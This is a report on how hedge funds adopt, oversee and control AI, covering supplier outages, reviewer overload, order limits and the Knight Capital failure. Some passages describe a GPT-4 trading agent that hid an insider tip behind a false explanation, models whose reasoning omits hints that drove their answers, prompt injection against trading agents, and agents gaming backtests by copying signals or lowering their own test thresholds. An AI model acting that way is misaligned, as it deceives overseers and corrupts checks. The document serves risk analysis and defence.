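The test was mild because Fable 5 was three days old, too new for most firms to have approved it for anything important. Even in July, after its return, it accounted for only 8.0% of spending on Anthropic's models, compared with 28.0% for Opus 4.8, according to billing data from 70,000 companies quoted by Willison (2026). Those companies come from every industry, so hedge funds' spending may differ.

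No hedge fund or asset manager seems to have said publicly what it did during the withdrawal. That may be because little went wrong, but funds rarely publicize their failures. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a law firm's note, told companies to work out how far their tools relied on AI models and what they would need to keep operating. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared reliance on a few models to the systemic risks of 2008 (Stan, 2026, *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis, warns of AI*). The comparison is more accurate about hidden dependence than about damage, since no financial firm is known to have suffered a serious loss.

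### When a model changes under the same name

Fable 5 returned with new filters that send some requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic expected them to flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often, CyberScoop reports. Users get a notice when a request is rerouted. Before June 11, a filter had reduced the quality of some answers without notice to developers, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a website that relied on second-hand reports.

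A small test shows how much such a change can affect results. The benchmark project BridgeMind ran its coding tasks on Fable 5 before and after the withdrawal, and the debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9, even though the model had not become worse at debugging. In one set of 12 debugging tasks, 9 went to Opus 4.8 instead and counted as zero, according to Rentier Digital, a personal blog. A fund sending those nine requests would still have received answers, but from a model it might never have tested for the job.

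Announced upgrades can also cause problems. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 checks its own work more than earlier models did, so old instructions to verify its answers make it check too much. A fund that switched to the new model without removing those instructions would get slower research and might not know why.

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that firms have limited sight of changes in a model's performance and of suppliers' update schedules. A fund can check for changes by asking the model the same 200 questions every morning. If the model normally gets 170 right and the questions were new each day, chance alone would move the total by about 5, so a fall to 165 would prove little. Repeating the questions also lets the fund see which answers changed, and 30 new answers overnight would be a clear warning even if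 the total was still 170. DIGIT reports that only around half of the 105 firms carried out ongoing monitoring of their AI.

### What the supplier can see

A fund that uses a rented model to test the backlog signal must send the supplier the idea, and often the data and code. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get around the safeguards. A fund that sends 1,000 requests a day would have about 30,000 stored on its supplier's computers at any time.

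A thief who broke into an AI supplier's computers could steal unpublished trading ideas from many funds at once. The funds would lose profit, and whoever traded on the stolen ideas would crowd into the same positions.

PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026) describes banks' fear that sharing what they know with AI developers could help train future competitors. This fear concerns future products rather than a reported leak. Contracts can forbid training on a customer's data, but a fund has few ways to check that its supplier complies. Only about half of the firms in the detailed part of the UK survey reported leakage testing.

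### What the remedies cost

An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone can download and use to run the model. The table shows how open-weight models and three other remedies would affect each failure.

| Remedy | Outage | Withdrawal | Unannounced change | Leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Helps if they use different clouds | Helps unless an order covers them all | Helps if the fund compares their answers | Makes it more likely | Contracts and tests for each |
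| Open-weight model run in-house | Helps if the fund has spare machines | Helps | Prevents it | Helps | Chips and engineers |
| Fixed model version | No help | No help | Helps, except with filters | No help | Retesting when the version retires |
| Practised manual fallback | Helps | Helps for a while | Helps once somebody notices | No help | Staff time and narrower coverage |

A second supplier is useful only if the fund has already tested it. Many firms that pay both OpenAI and Google may use one for coding and the other for documents. Adding a supplier is also slow, and firms complained about long contract negotiations in the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026). Because capable models from different developers tend to give similar answers, the second supplier's model may also make the same mistakes as the first.

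Running a model in-house gives a fund the most control, and it does not always mean worse results. Bridgewater's version of the open-weight Qwen3-235B beat rented models on the firm's own filtering tasks. But at two bytes per weight, a model with 235 billion weights takes up 470 gigabytes. That requires at least six chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and more to serve many researchers at once. A fund that rents those chips from Amazon or Microsoft still depends on a cloud provider. A government could also ban a foreign model, even if it could not delete the fund's copy.

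Staying on a fixed model version is easy, and many companies seem to do it. In the July billing data, Opus 4.6 took 6.9% of spending on Anthropic's models, four times the share of the newer Opus 4.7. But a fixed version would not have helped with Fable 5, because Anthropic changed the filters around the model.

To fall back on manual work, the fund has to decide in advance what it will stop doing. If an AI reads 400 filings overnight and ten analysts can each read eight a day, the analysts will cover only 80 in a day, and someone must choose which. The fund could practise by switching the model off without warning for one day every quarter, which would affect fewer than 2% of its trading days. Without practice, the analysts may forget how to do the work.

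Most funds would probably get the best value by fixing the model version and keeping a tested second model on another cloud, but only for the few systems that affect positions. An in-house model makes sense for the research a fund most wants to keep secret.

### Who watches the suppliers

A fund can prepare for the loss of its own supplier, but it cannot see how many rivals depend on the same one. A 2023 UK law lets the Treasury designate a supplier to the financial sector as a "critical third party". The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA can then set rules for the supplier, demand information from it and investigate it (HM Treasury, 2024). The supplier's duties include testing how it would cope with severe disruption and reporting incidents to regulators and affected firms, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*.

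The first designations took effect on July 13, 2026, and covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On November 17 the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock is a huge asset manager that also supplies other institutions with Aladdin, its investment management platform.

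No specialist AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is among the nine. Google and Microsoft sell AI models as well as cloud services, but oversight applies only to their systemic services, and the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* does not mention any AI models.

In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee said that the Treasury must designate "the major AI and cloud providers" as critical third parties by the end of the year. The Bank of England told the committee in April that an AI supplier could qualify if its failure would threaten financial stability. After the July designations, the committee took a softer line, saying that the government might need to consider specific AI firms as their use expanded, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime*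 (2026). By early December, the Treasury had designated only the cloud providers.

The disagreement is partly about timing. OpenAI already serves most financial firms in the Cambridge survey, and rules written after a failure come too late to prevent it. But a supplier with many customers is not critical if they could all work without it for a week, and few firms yet let AI execute trades. UK firms must report more about their suppliers from 2027, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. That information should help to settle the question.

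The EU's equivalent is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and to plan how they would leave a supplier that supports an important function. European supervisors also directly oversee the most critical suppliers, of which Linklaters counts 19 so far. The supervisors' November 2025 list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist AI developer.

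Neither regime could have kept Fable 5 running in June, because the order came from the US government. Weeks later, the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, warned that the concentration of leading AI companies outside the EU created "strategic dependency", according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). If the UK had designated Anthropic beforehand, regulators could have made it rehearse a sudden withdrawal and keep affected firms informed, but a London fund would still have needed another model by Monday.

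## How firms oversee their AI, and what is missing

Regulators can require a cloud provider to rehearse a breakdown, but they do not check the individual recommendations a rented model makes to a portfolio manager. The fund has to do that itself, and it can assign a person to check the AI before it acts, while it acts or afterwards.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

A firm can have a person approve each action the AI takes (a human in the loop) or watch the AI and step in when needed (a human on the loop). It can also have someone review the records afterwards and change the system if needed.

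| Oversight | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | A forbidden share, an absurd size, a weak argument | Facts the AI left out; patterns across many trades |
| Supervision with power to intervene | A flood of orders, a growing loss | Damage within seconds; errors that look like ordinary trading |
| Review afterwards | Slow patterns, such as one news source behind most losing trades | Rare errors, and anything that had to be stopped at once |

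Suppose a coding error makes an agent buy 2,000 Harrow shares every second instead of every fifteen minutes. A person who had to approve each order would stop the agent at the second request. If a supervisor took 90 seconds to notice the problem, understand it and stop the agent, it would buy 180,000 shares, worth $9 million at $50 each, when the fund wanted only $2 million. Firms therefore also set automatic limits on orders, which work even if nobody is watching.

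Other errors become visible only over many trades. An agent might discard every article about a customer postponing its orders. Each trade it proposed would look sensible by itself, so neither an approver nor a supervisor would object. Someone who compared three months of trades with the discarded articles would have a good chance of spotting the problem.

Reviewers rarely have time to check everything, though. If an agent makes 2,000 trades a month and 20 are flawed, a random sample of 100 has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them. If only 2 are flawed, the chance is about 10%.

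Review works best when mistakes are easy to correct. Two or three employees at Redding Ridge used to spend hours each week writing reports on loan purchases, sales and settlements. Software now writes them and staff check the output daily, according to Robinson. Staff can fix a wrong settlement report the next morning, but a fund that has bought the wrong shares must sell them at whatever price the market offers.

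### One reviewer and 400 proposals

Requiring a person to approve each AI proposal offers less protection when the reviewer doesn't have time to check it properly. A reviewer who receives 400 proposals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. A two-page investment case might run to 800 words, which takes more than three minutes to read at an ordinary speed. She could not finish it, let alone open the five documents it might cite. At ten minutes each, she could check 48 proposals a day.

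She also finds few bad proposals. If 2% of them are bad, or one in 50, she sees about one an hour. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right 98% of the time.

The fund could have the reviewer spend ten minutes on each of the 20 largest proposals, which leaves 44 seconds for each of the others. That makes sense if the largest trades are the most dangerous. Alternatively, it could limit the AI to the number of proposals that people can check, but it would then lose much of the speed it was paying for.

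A third option is to test the reviewer. Airport security systems insert images of weapons into scans of real luggage to check whether screeners notice, and a fund could similarly mix 20 deliberately faulty proposals into the queue. If she caught 12 of them, the fund should expect to miss about three of the eight real faulty proposals each day. Twenty is a small sample, so her true detection rate could be from about 40% to nearly 80%, but that is still more than most funds can learn from an approval record. No large fund seems to have said publicly that it runs such tests.

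### Deferring to the machine

More time does not solve the whole problem, because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when they could have found the error.

In a 2023 medical study, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. Expertise helped, but wrong suggestions still often misled these specialists, even though they were doing their ordinary work.

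The percentages for radiologists do not apply to traders, but the habit may be harder to break in finance. Whether a trade makes money depends partly on luck, so the result gives a manager poor feedback on whether she was right to trust the model.

Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) asked 230 US banking professionals in April which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safeguards. The most common answer, chosen by 34%, was automation bias. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure how often bankers defer to AI.

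Automation bias can affect a single decision by an attentive person, while the "cognitive surrender" that Man Group's Greg Bond warned about develops over time. According to Hedgeweek, Bond argued that judgement, collaboration and critical thinking remain essential, particularly because human behaviour ultimately drives markets. AI Street's *Citadel reveals AI assistant* quotes Citadel's technology chief, Umesh Subramanian, expressing a similar worry about the firm's portfolio managers (PMs): "We don't want PMs offloading their human investment judgment to AI."

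Neither firm has published a way to tell whether this is happening. One inexpensive method is to have the manager write down her own view before she sees the AI's. If she writes that she would buy $500,000 of Harrow and then approves $2 million, the fund has a record of how much the AI changed her decision. After a few hundred decisions, it can check whether the AI changed them just as much when it turned out to be wrong.

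In merger tests at Balyasny, a specialised AI predicted the outcomes of deals better than the market's odds did, and a manager who overruled such a system on instinct might well do worse than one who deferred to it. A fund therefore wants its managers to disagree with the AI when they have good reason to, without distrusting everything it produces. It can find out when their disagreement is justified only by recording what they thought.

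### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

A reviewer with little time relies heavily on the AI's explanation. The GPT-4 agent that traded on a merger tip in 2023 gave its manager a false explanation for the trade. Its private reasoning mentioned the tip, but reading an AI's private reasoning does not always reveal the truth.

A language model's explanation may leave out the factors that determined its answer, because the model produces the explanation in the same way as any other text and nothing forces it to list them. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured option A. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In the remaining cases, the reasoning argued for the answer without mentioning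 the hint.

Both models are old, and the hints were artificial, but a research file contains plenty of natural hints. An enthusiastic broker's note could lead a model to recommend buying Harrow, and the model's explanation could then cite growth in the order backlog instead.

A fund can test for this by changing the facts in the file. Suppose the model recommends buying in 19 of 20 runs with the real file. The fund then changes backlog growth from 12% to 4%, the same as sales growth, and the model still recommends buying in 18 of 20 runs. The backlog evidently matters little, regardless of the model's explanation. If the model recommends buying in only 6 of 20 runs after the fund removes the broker's note, the recommendation depended mostly on the note.

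This test needs no access to the model's internal workings, so it also works on a rented model. However, it covers only the facts somebody thinks to change. Testing one changed fact for each of 400 proposals at this rate would take 16,000 runs a day, so a fund would probably use the test only for large positions and new kinds of trade.

The problem is smaller when the AI writes a fixed rule, as Man Group's AlphaGPT does. A committee can read the code and see what the rule will do, even if the agent gave a misleading reason for inventing it. The reason still matters for judging whether the pattern behind the rule will last.

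### The controls that firms describe

A firm cannot oversee agents it does not know about. Two Sigma, a large quantitative hedge fund firm, automatically registers every agent that staff build through its approved internal frameworks. John Feminella, a senior vice president there, told an October 2026 conference that the register records each agent's owner, purpose and tools, and the systems it can connect to. When an employee leaves, the firm can find the agents that no longer have an owner.

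Feminella also argued that controls should depend on what an agent does, with less scrutiny for one that summarises support tickets than for one that deploys production software. His other proposals included limits on access, shared evaluations and checks on agents' actions as they run. He was speaking in a personal capacity, so his proposals are not evidence of what Two Sigma requires.

A register built this way misses anything outside the approved frameworks. If an analyst pastes Harrow's accounts into a chatbot on his own phone, the register will not include it. *Charting the course*, a report from the hedge fund trade body AIMA, calls this "shadow adoption" and quotes experienced AI users who believe it is far more common than many fund managers realise.

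Andrew Janian, Citadel's interim chief technology officer, told a Bloomberg conference in New York that strict controls keep agents from operating outside designated environments, according to Hedgeweek. The usual tool for this is a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer system where an agent might read approved data and run its own code but have no connection to live trading. A sandbox offers the same protection whether the agent misbehaves because of a bug, a misunderstanding or an attack. Two of the seven published trading agents whose code Wang and Saxena examined run model-written code directly on the host computer, without a sandbox, though these are academic prototypes.

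At the Bloomberg conference, a Bridgewater partner who helped found its AIA team said that keeping autonomous agents from exposing the firm to security or operational risks was still an unsolved problem. Firms seldom volunteer such problems, so his remark is more credible than a claim that everything is under control.

The problem is hard partly because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the AI will read. Wang and Saxena cite evidence that it still works against GPT-5-class models and recent versions of Claude and Gemini. A sandbox would stop a hijacked agent from sending an order. But the agent could still write a persuasive recommendation to buy shares the attacker owns, and a reviewer with 72 seconds might approve it.

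Logs let a firm work out afterwards what went wrong. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a commentary from the University of Texas's McCombs School of Business, describes a system at D. E. Shaw in which desks build their own tools while a central team enforces the logging of prompts. It also reports that Bridgewater's dashboards require a portfolio manager to sign off on any suggested trade. If that rule covers Bridgewater's AI fund, it would help settle who approves the fund's trades.

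The commentary is secondhand and should be read with some caution. It describes AlphaGPT as a tool for drafting trade rationales and spotting anomalies, whereas Man Group has said the system invents and tests signals. In any case, an investigator would need more than the prompts to reconstruct a purchase of Harrow. The firm must also keep the documents the agent read, the model version, each tool's results and the timestamps, all in a place where the agent cannot edit them.

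In independent validation, people who did not build a system, and whose pay does not depend on it, look for its flaws. Man Group's committees are the closest public example, although the firm has not said who sits on them or how their members are paid. Validators should test the running system as well as its description. Wang and Saxena rated the seven agents first from their papers and then from their code, and the ratings agreed in only 39 of 63 cases. Four of the agents lacked a component that their own paper or documentation described.

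AI can help with checking. Cambridge Associates' *ODD in Focus AI Usage Governance and Compliance* (2026) notes that compliance and legal teams at investment managers already use it for testing and surveillance. But when Wang and Saxena had a language model rate the same kinds of design that they had rated, its ratings differed from theirs on 53% of individual judgements. The human ratings may not always have been right, but the result suggests that a firm should not replace its human validators with a model, especially one that may share the weaknesses of the system it is checking.

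In a staged release, a firm gives an AI more money or freedom only after it has done well with less. Bridgewater, for example, ran its AI strategy with about $100 million from its main fund before opening a separate fund with almost $2 billion. Each stage can reveal different faults. Simulated trading finds broken code but shows little about price impact, because it sends no real orders. Trading with $100 million shows some of that impact, but the full fund's orders would be about twenty times larger.

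When something goes wrong, an incident report records what happened and what the firm changed, so that another team does not repeat the mistake. In October 2026, Anthropic published an account of unintended actions its models took on real websites. Investment firms seem to publish nothing comparable about their own AI.

### The Two Sigma case

The clearest public example of a firm failing to control its investment models involved a person rather than an AI agent. In January 2025 Two Sigma settled SEC charges that it had failed to address known weaknesses in its controls over who could change its live models. According to the SEC, employees had recognised the weaknesses by March 2019, but the firm did not fix them until August 2023. In the meantime, staff could, without approval, change settings that approved models relied on.

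The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Jian Wu, a Two Sigma employee, secretly changed at least fourteen of the firm's models between November 2021 and August 2023. According to the SEC, he told the firm that the models produced unique forecasts, when his changes had made them largely copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. He received millions of dollars in incentive pay.

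When one model copies another's forecast, the fund's bets become more concentrated, even if the forecast is good. Suppose a fund puts $10 million behind each of ten equally risky models whose results are unrelated. If one model secretly copies another, $20 million depends on the same forecast. The fund's expected profit stays the same, but its volatility rises by about 10%.

The copy would also pass a test of its results, because it is as accurate as the original. To find it, somebody would have to compare its forecasts with those of every other model, or compare the live version with the approved one.

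The SEC says the changes made Two Sigma trade in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that it had not intended, and caused at least $165 million of harm to certain clients. Two Sigma repaid them and paid $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the findings. Wu faces civil and criminal charges, which remain allegations. In September 2025 prosecutors described him as a fugitive, according to Foley's *Parallel SEC-Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025).

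The alleged changes began 32 months after employees had recognised the weakness. Two Sigma could probably have prevented the changes by closing off unapproved access in that time, without having to predict what Wu would do.

### When an agent can edit the code

A programming agent with the same access could do the same damage much faster, since it could change fourteen models in an afternoon, while Wu allegedly took 21 months.

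An AI agent could do roughly what Wu is accused of without a bonus as a motive, and without anyone intending to deceive the firm. If a firm tells an agent to produce new signals and keeps those that do well in a backtest, the easiest way for the agent to succeed may be to slightly alter a signal that already works.

The most important protection is to separate the right to propose a change from the right to put it into live trading. The AI agent edits a copy, and a separate account that the agent cannot use moves the approved version into trading. The agent should also be unable to edit its own tests, since lowering the pass mark is easier than improving the trading signal.

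The firm can then check that nobody has changed the model since approval. Software can compute a short fingerprint of a file, which changes if even one character of the file does. The firm stores the approved model's fingerprint, computes the current model's fingerprint before trading starts each morning, and keeps the model switched off if the two differ. The check has to include stored settings as well as code because, in Harrow's case, changing one number in the settings could raise the maximum holding from 2% of capital to 20% without altering the code.

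Finally, the fund should compare each new signal with its existing ones. If the new signal's forecasts have a correlation of 0.98 with an older signal's, the fund should treat it as a duplicate, however good its backtest looks.

The volume of changes makes review harder. About 750 people at Man Group use Claude Code. If each submitted four changes a day, an illustrative figure, the firm would have 3,000 to check. At ten minutes each, that would take 500 hours, or a full day's work for more than 60 people. Most changes would concern reports and research tools that cannot place a trade, so a firm that knows which ones affect live models can have its reviewers concentrate on those.

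### How common these controls are

The best recent figures come from the Investment Adviser Association's *Survey* (2026), which covered compliance professionals at 411 US investment advisers and ran from late April through May 2026. It found that 80% of the firms had formally adopted AI tools.

| Control | Share of firms that have it |
|---|---|
| Policy on how staff may use AI | 86% |
| Inventory of AI tools | 86% |
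| AI governance committee | 59% |
| Formal policy or procedure for human oversight of AI outputs | 48% |
| Procedures for testing and validating outputs | 37% |
| Policy on third parties' use of AI | 30% |
| Incident plan updated for AI failures | 14% |

Firms have mostly finished the parts of AI oversight that require a document or a list, but are well behind on the parts that require someone to check the AI's work. At least 40% of the firms that use AI have no oversight policy, even if every firm with a policy uses AI. By the same calculation, more than 80% of the firms that use AI have not updated their incident plans.

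These advisers are of all kinds. InvestmentNews' *AI compliance testing surges as SEC steps up scrutiny of advisers* (2026) reports that 70% restrict AI to internal work such as drafting messages and summarising research, while 10% allow uses that involve clients. A fund that lets AI invent signals needs an elaborate testing procedure, but a small adviser that only uses it to summarise broker notes does not.

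Many firms also lack the staff to oversee their AI. In the same survey, 45% had compliance teams of two to five people, and about 60% of chief compliance officers held another job as well. Only 7% had a formal process for assessing "fourth parties", their suppliers' own suppliers. If a fund rents a model from Anthropic that runs on Amazon's computers, Amazon is the fourth party.

Governance committees have become more common. Business Wire's *Financial services firms rapidly integrate AI* (2025) reports that 48% of firms had one in autumn 2025, up from 32% a year earlier, though the two figures come from different samples.

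The AIMA survey covers 150 hedge fund managers with about $788 billion in assets in the first half of 2025. Of these, 95% used generative AI at work, but only 53% had a staff policy on it, up from 37% in late 2023. Roughly a fifth said they did not need one. Among managers with less than $1 billion, half reported no restrictions on using generative AI tools, six times the rate at larger firms. Many firms have probably written policies since then.

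None of the more than 100 hedge fund managers Hedgeweek surveyed in early 2026 expressed concern about the risks or limitations of generative AI, according to its article *AI has overtaken talent as hedge funds’ top priority. Now what?*. The article is sponsored content, and the result is hard to reconcile with AIMA's finding that managers of all sizes worried about leaking data to outside tools.

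The Dutch regulator AFM surveyed 323 institutions and found that 53% used AI or planned to, according to RegAlert's *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *Use of AI by asset managers* (2026) reports that 26% had no policy on AI and 35% had no technical or procedural controls for it. For generative AI, 72% had no such controls, although some of these institutions may not use generative AI. AFM's *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026) reports that asset managers mainly use AI to collect information and analyse data. The missing controls therefore matter less now than they will if more firms use AI to improve their trading.

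Larger firms report stricter rules. Three in four asset management and private equity organisations require a person to validate what AI agents produce, according to KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026). This check helps only if the person knows how to do it. In the survey's next round, 41% of 100 leaders from US firms in this sector with annual revenues of at least $1 billion named human oversight skills among the biggest challenges to deploying agents (KPMG, 2026).

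The most widely repeated figure, from American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, is wrong, and Wang and Saxena repeat it. It comes from the April survey by Wolters Kluwer, which covered banks, not funds. The 230 professionals surveyed each chose the one area of AI incident response in which their institution was least prepared. Regulatory reporting of AI failures drew 38% of the answers and kill switches drew 34%. The 72% figure is the sum of the two, but a bank that is least prepared in an area does not necessarily lack it altogether.

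The survey asked respondents to choose their bank's weakest preparation from four options, so a bank with a good kill switch could still choose it if its other preparations were better. A Wolters Kluwer press release (2026) introduced the error of treating this choice as a report that the bank had no kill switch, saying that 34% had reported that kill switches "aren't in place". Two of the options drew 72% of the answers, compared with the half expected by chance. This suggests that they are relatively weak spots, but it doesn't show how many banks lack either.

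### What an outsider can check

Investors can ask a fund about its controls before they invest. AIMA's *Front‑office Gen AI adoption shifts from ‘if’ to ‘when’* reports that 29% of the 18 large institutional investors it surveyed in 2025, or about five, already had specific questions about generative AI in their questionnaires. Another 29% expected to add some that year. One investor told AIMA that it mainly asks for the manager's AI policy and examples of how the manager's teams use AI.

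Cambridge Associates, which vets managers for its clients, says its risk assessments depend on how a manager uses AI and how strong the manager's controls are. A written policy is weak evidence that controls are strong. Two Sigma's employees knew about the weakness in its models for more than four years, and an investor who had read only the firm's policies would probably have missed it. Investors would learn more by asking about results, such as how many proposals reviewers rejected last quarter or how long the firm took to find the last unauthorised change.

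The table lists what is public about each practice. "Secondhand" means that the account comes from an outside commentator.

| Practice | Public evidence | Firm | What nobody outside can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee approval of AI signals | Statements by executives | Man Group | How many signals the committee rejects |
| Sign-off on suggested trades | Secondhand | Bridgewater | Whether it covers the AI fund, and how long managers spend on each trade |
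| Daily review of AI output | Conference talk | Redding Ridge | How many errors staff find or miss |
| Register of agents | Conference talk | Two Sigma | How many agents are missing from it |
| Confinement of agents | Remark at a conference | Citadel | Whether an agent has ever got out |
| Prompt logs | Secondhand | D. E. Shaw | Whether anyone reads them, and what else the firm keeps |
| Limits on who can change live models | SEC settlement after a failure | Two Sigma | How well the new limits work, and whether rivals have the same weakness |
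| Staged release | Size of the trial and of the later fund | Bridgewater | What result would have stopped the launch |
| Tests of reviewers' attention | None found | None found | Whether any fund runs them |
| Incident reports on AI | None found | None found | How many incidents there have been |

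## Order limits, kill switches and trading halts

A reviewer who approves an AI's proposals has to judge whether they make sense. Other controls check only an order's price, its size and how much the firm has already bought, so they work the same way whether the order came from a typing error, a broken program or a misbehaving agent. The table lists these controls by scope, starting with those that apply to a single order.

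| Control | Who runs it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Price check | The trading firm | Blocks a bid of $500 for a $50 Harrow share |
| Size check | The trading firm | Blocks an order for 4 million shares when the fund wanted 40,000 |
| Position limit | The trading firm | Blocks purchases that would take the holding above $2 million |
| Loss limit | The trading firm | Stops a strategy that has lost $100,000 in a day |
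| Kill switch | The trading firm | Cancels all open orders at once |
| Credit limit | The firm's broker | Blocks orders larger than the client can pay for |
| Single-share pause | The exchange | Stops all trading in Harrow for five minutes |
| Market-wide halt | All US exchanges | Stops trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day |

### Checks inside the firm

Each order from the faulty agent that buys 2,000 Harrow shares every second would pass a check on single orders, because its price and size are sensible. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, therefore expects firms to compare the running total with the original order (*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026). EU rules also require a throttle, which disables a strategy after a set number of repeats until a designated employee turns it back on. With a limit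 of 20 repeats, the agent would buy 40,000 shares in 20 seconds and stop. The fund would own the $2 million of Harrow it wanted but would have paid more than it planned.

ESMA distinguishes between hard blocks, which refuse an order and which a trader can't override, and soft blocks, which only warn the trader. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The bank's hard blocks stopped $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed a warning about the rest, and the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. Share prices in the Nordic countries briefly crashed. Soft blocks don't constrain an AI agent that can dismiss the warnings itself.

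A kill switch has to work quickly and cover all of a firm's orders. ESMA says that a single decision by the firm should be enough to withdraw all its orders or any group of them. But the switch cancels only unfilled orders. If the fund has bought its Harrow shares but not yet sold the index futures that protect it from a general market fall, stopping the system leaves it with $2 million of unprotected shares, and somebody then has to trade by hand.

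### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker and market maker, handled about a tenth of US share trading in 2012. On August 1 it lost more than $460 million because of old software that involved no AI. The account below comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, used a counter to stop when it had filled the customer's order. Knight retired Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused Power Peg's old "on" switch, but a technician did not install it on one of the eight servers.

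| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | Knight's system sends the first of 97 emails to staff reporting the error "Power Peg disabled"; nobody acts on them |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and the eighth server starts filling the same customers' orders over and over |
| Around 9:30 | Senior staff see a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit |
| 9:30 to about 10:15 | Technicians look for the fault while the router keeps trading; they remove the new software from the seven working servers, which then start to fail too |
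| About 10:15 | Knight stops the orders |

The router had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight owned $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short $3.15 billion of others. These unwanted positions grew by almost $150 million a minute on average. At that rate, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second. Each minute of trading eventually cost Knight about $10 million.

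Knight's trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the volume.

| Control | What Knight had | What a working control could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Second person to check new software | No such requirement | Found the missed server before August 1 |
| Comparison of orders entering and leaving the router | None | Shown that it was sending far more than customers had ordered |
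| Price check | A 9.5% limit that did not cover orders received before the opening | Stopped only the most extreme prices |
| Position limit | $2 million, with no link to the router | Blocked new orders almost at once |
| Monitoring | A screen that gave no alerts, did not show the limits and lagged in heavy trading | Warned staff how large the position was |
| Shutdown procedure | None | Told staff when to disconnect the router |

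Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally traded on test data and lost almost $7.5 million. The firm fixed that desk's problem without asking whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

Several of these controls could have worked without anyone knowing what had gone wrong. The technicians understood their software far better than anyone understands a frontier model, but their attempt to repair it made things worse. An automatic position limit would have stopped the router while they were still looking for the fault.

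### What the rules require, and of whom

Knight broke the Market Access Rule, which the SEC introduced in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Knight paid $12 million in the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

The rule applies to brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to an exchange, including those that let customers use their connection. They must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits for each customer and for the firm as a whole. They must also block orders that look like duplicates or have an obviously wrong price or size. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that said only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and he did not notice that this differed from what the rule required.

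A hedge fund that isn't a broker has no duties under this rule. Its brokers' limits still apply to its orders, but each broker sees only the orders it receives. If four brokers each allow a fund to buy $50 million of shares, a faulty agent could buy $200 million without breaching any of their limits.

The EU's rules put more duties on the trading firm. MiFID II, its main law on securities markets, covers algorithmic trading, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, sets out the details. Before a firm starts using an algorithm, it must limit the algorithm's orders, positions, instruments and exchanges. It must have a kill switch and be able to trace every order to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client. Both the trader and an independent risk team must watch the trading, and alerts must reach them within five seconds.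 Knight's losses averaged about $850,000 every five seconds.

RTS 6 applies to investment firms that trade with algorithms and to those that give clients direct access to an exchange. Managers of hedge funds and mutual funds generally fall under separate EU laws. When such a manager trades through another firm's connection, ESMA holds that firm responsible for the controls.

The definition of algorithmic trading determines whether RTS 6 applies when a fund uses AI. If an AI suggests buying Harrow shares and a manager chooses the price, size and timing and enters the order by hand, RTS 6 does not apply. If the AI also sets the quantity at 40,000 shares, ESMA counts it as algorithmic trading, even when a manager approves the order. ESMA's briefing is non-binding guidance, but under ESMA's reading a fund cannot avoid the rules simply by having a person approve each order.

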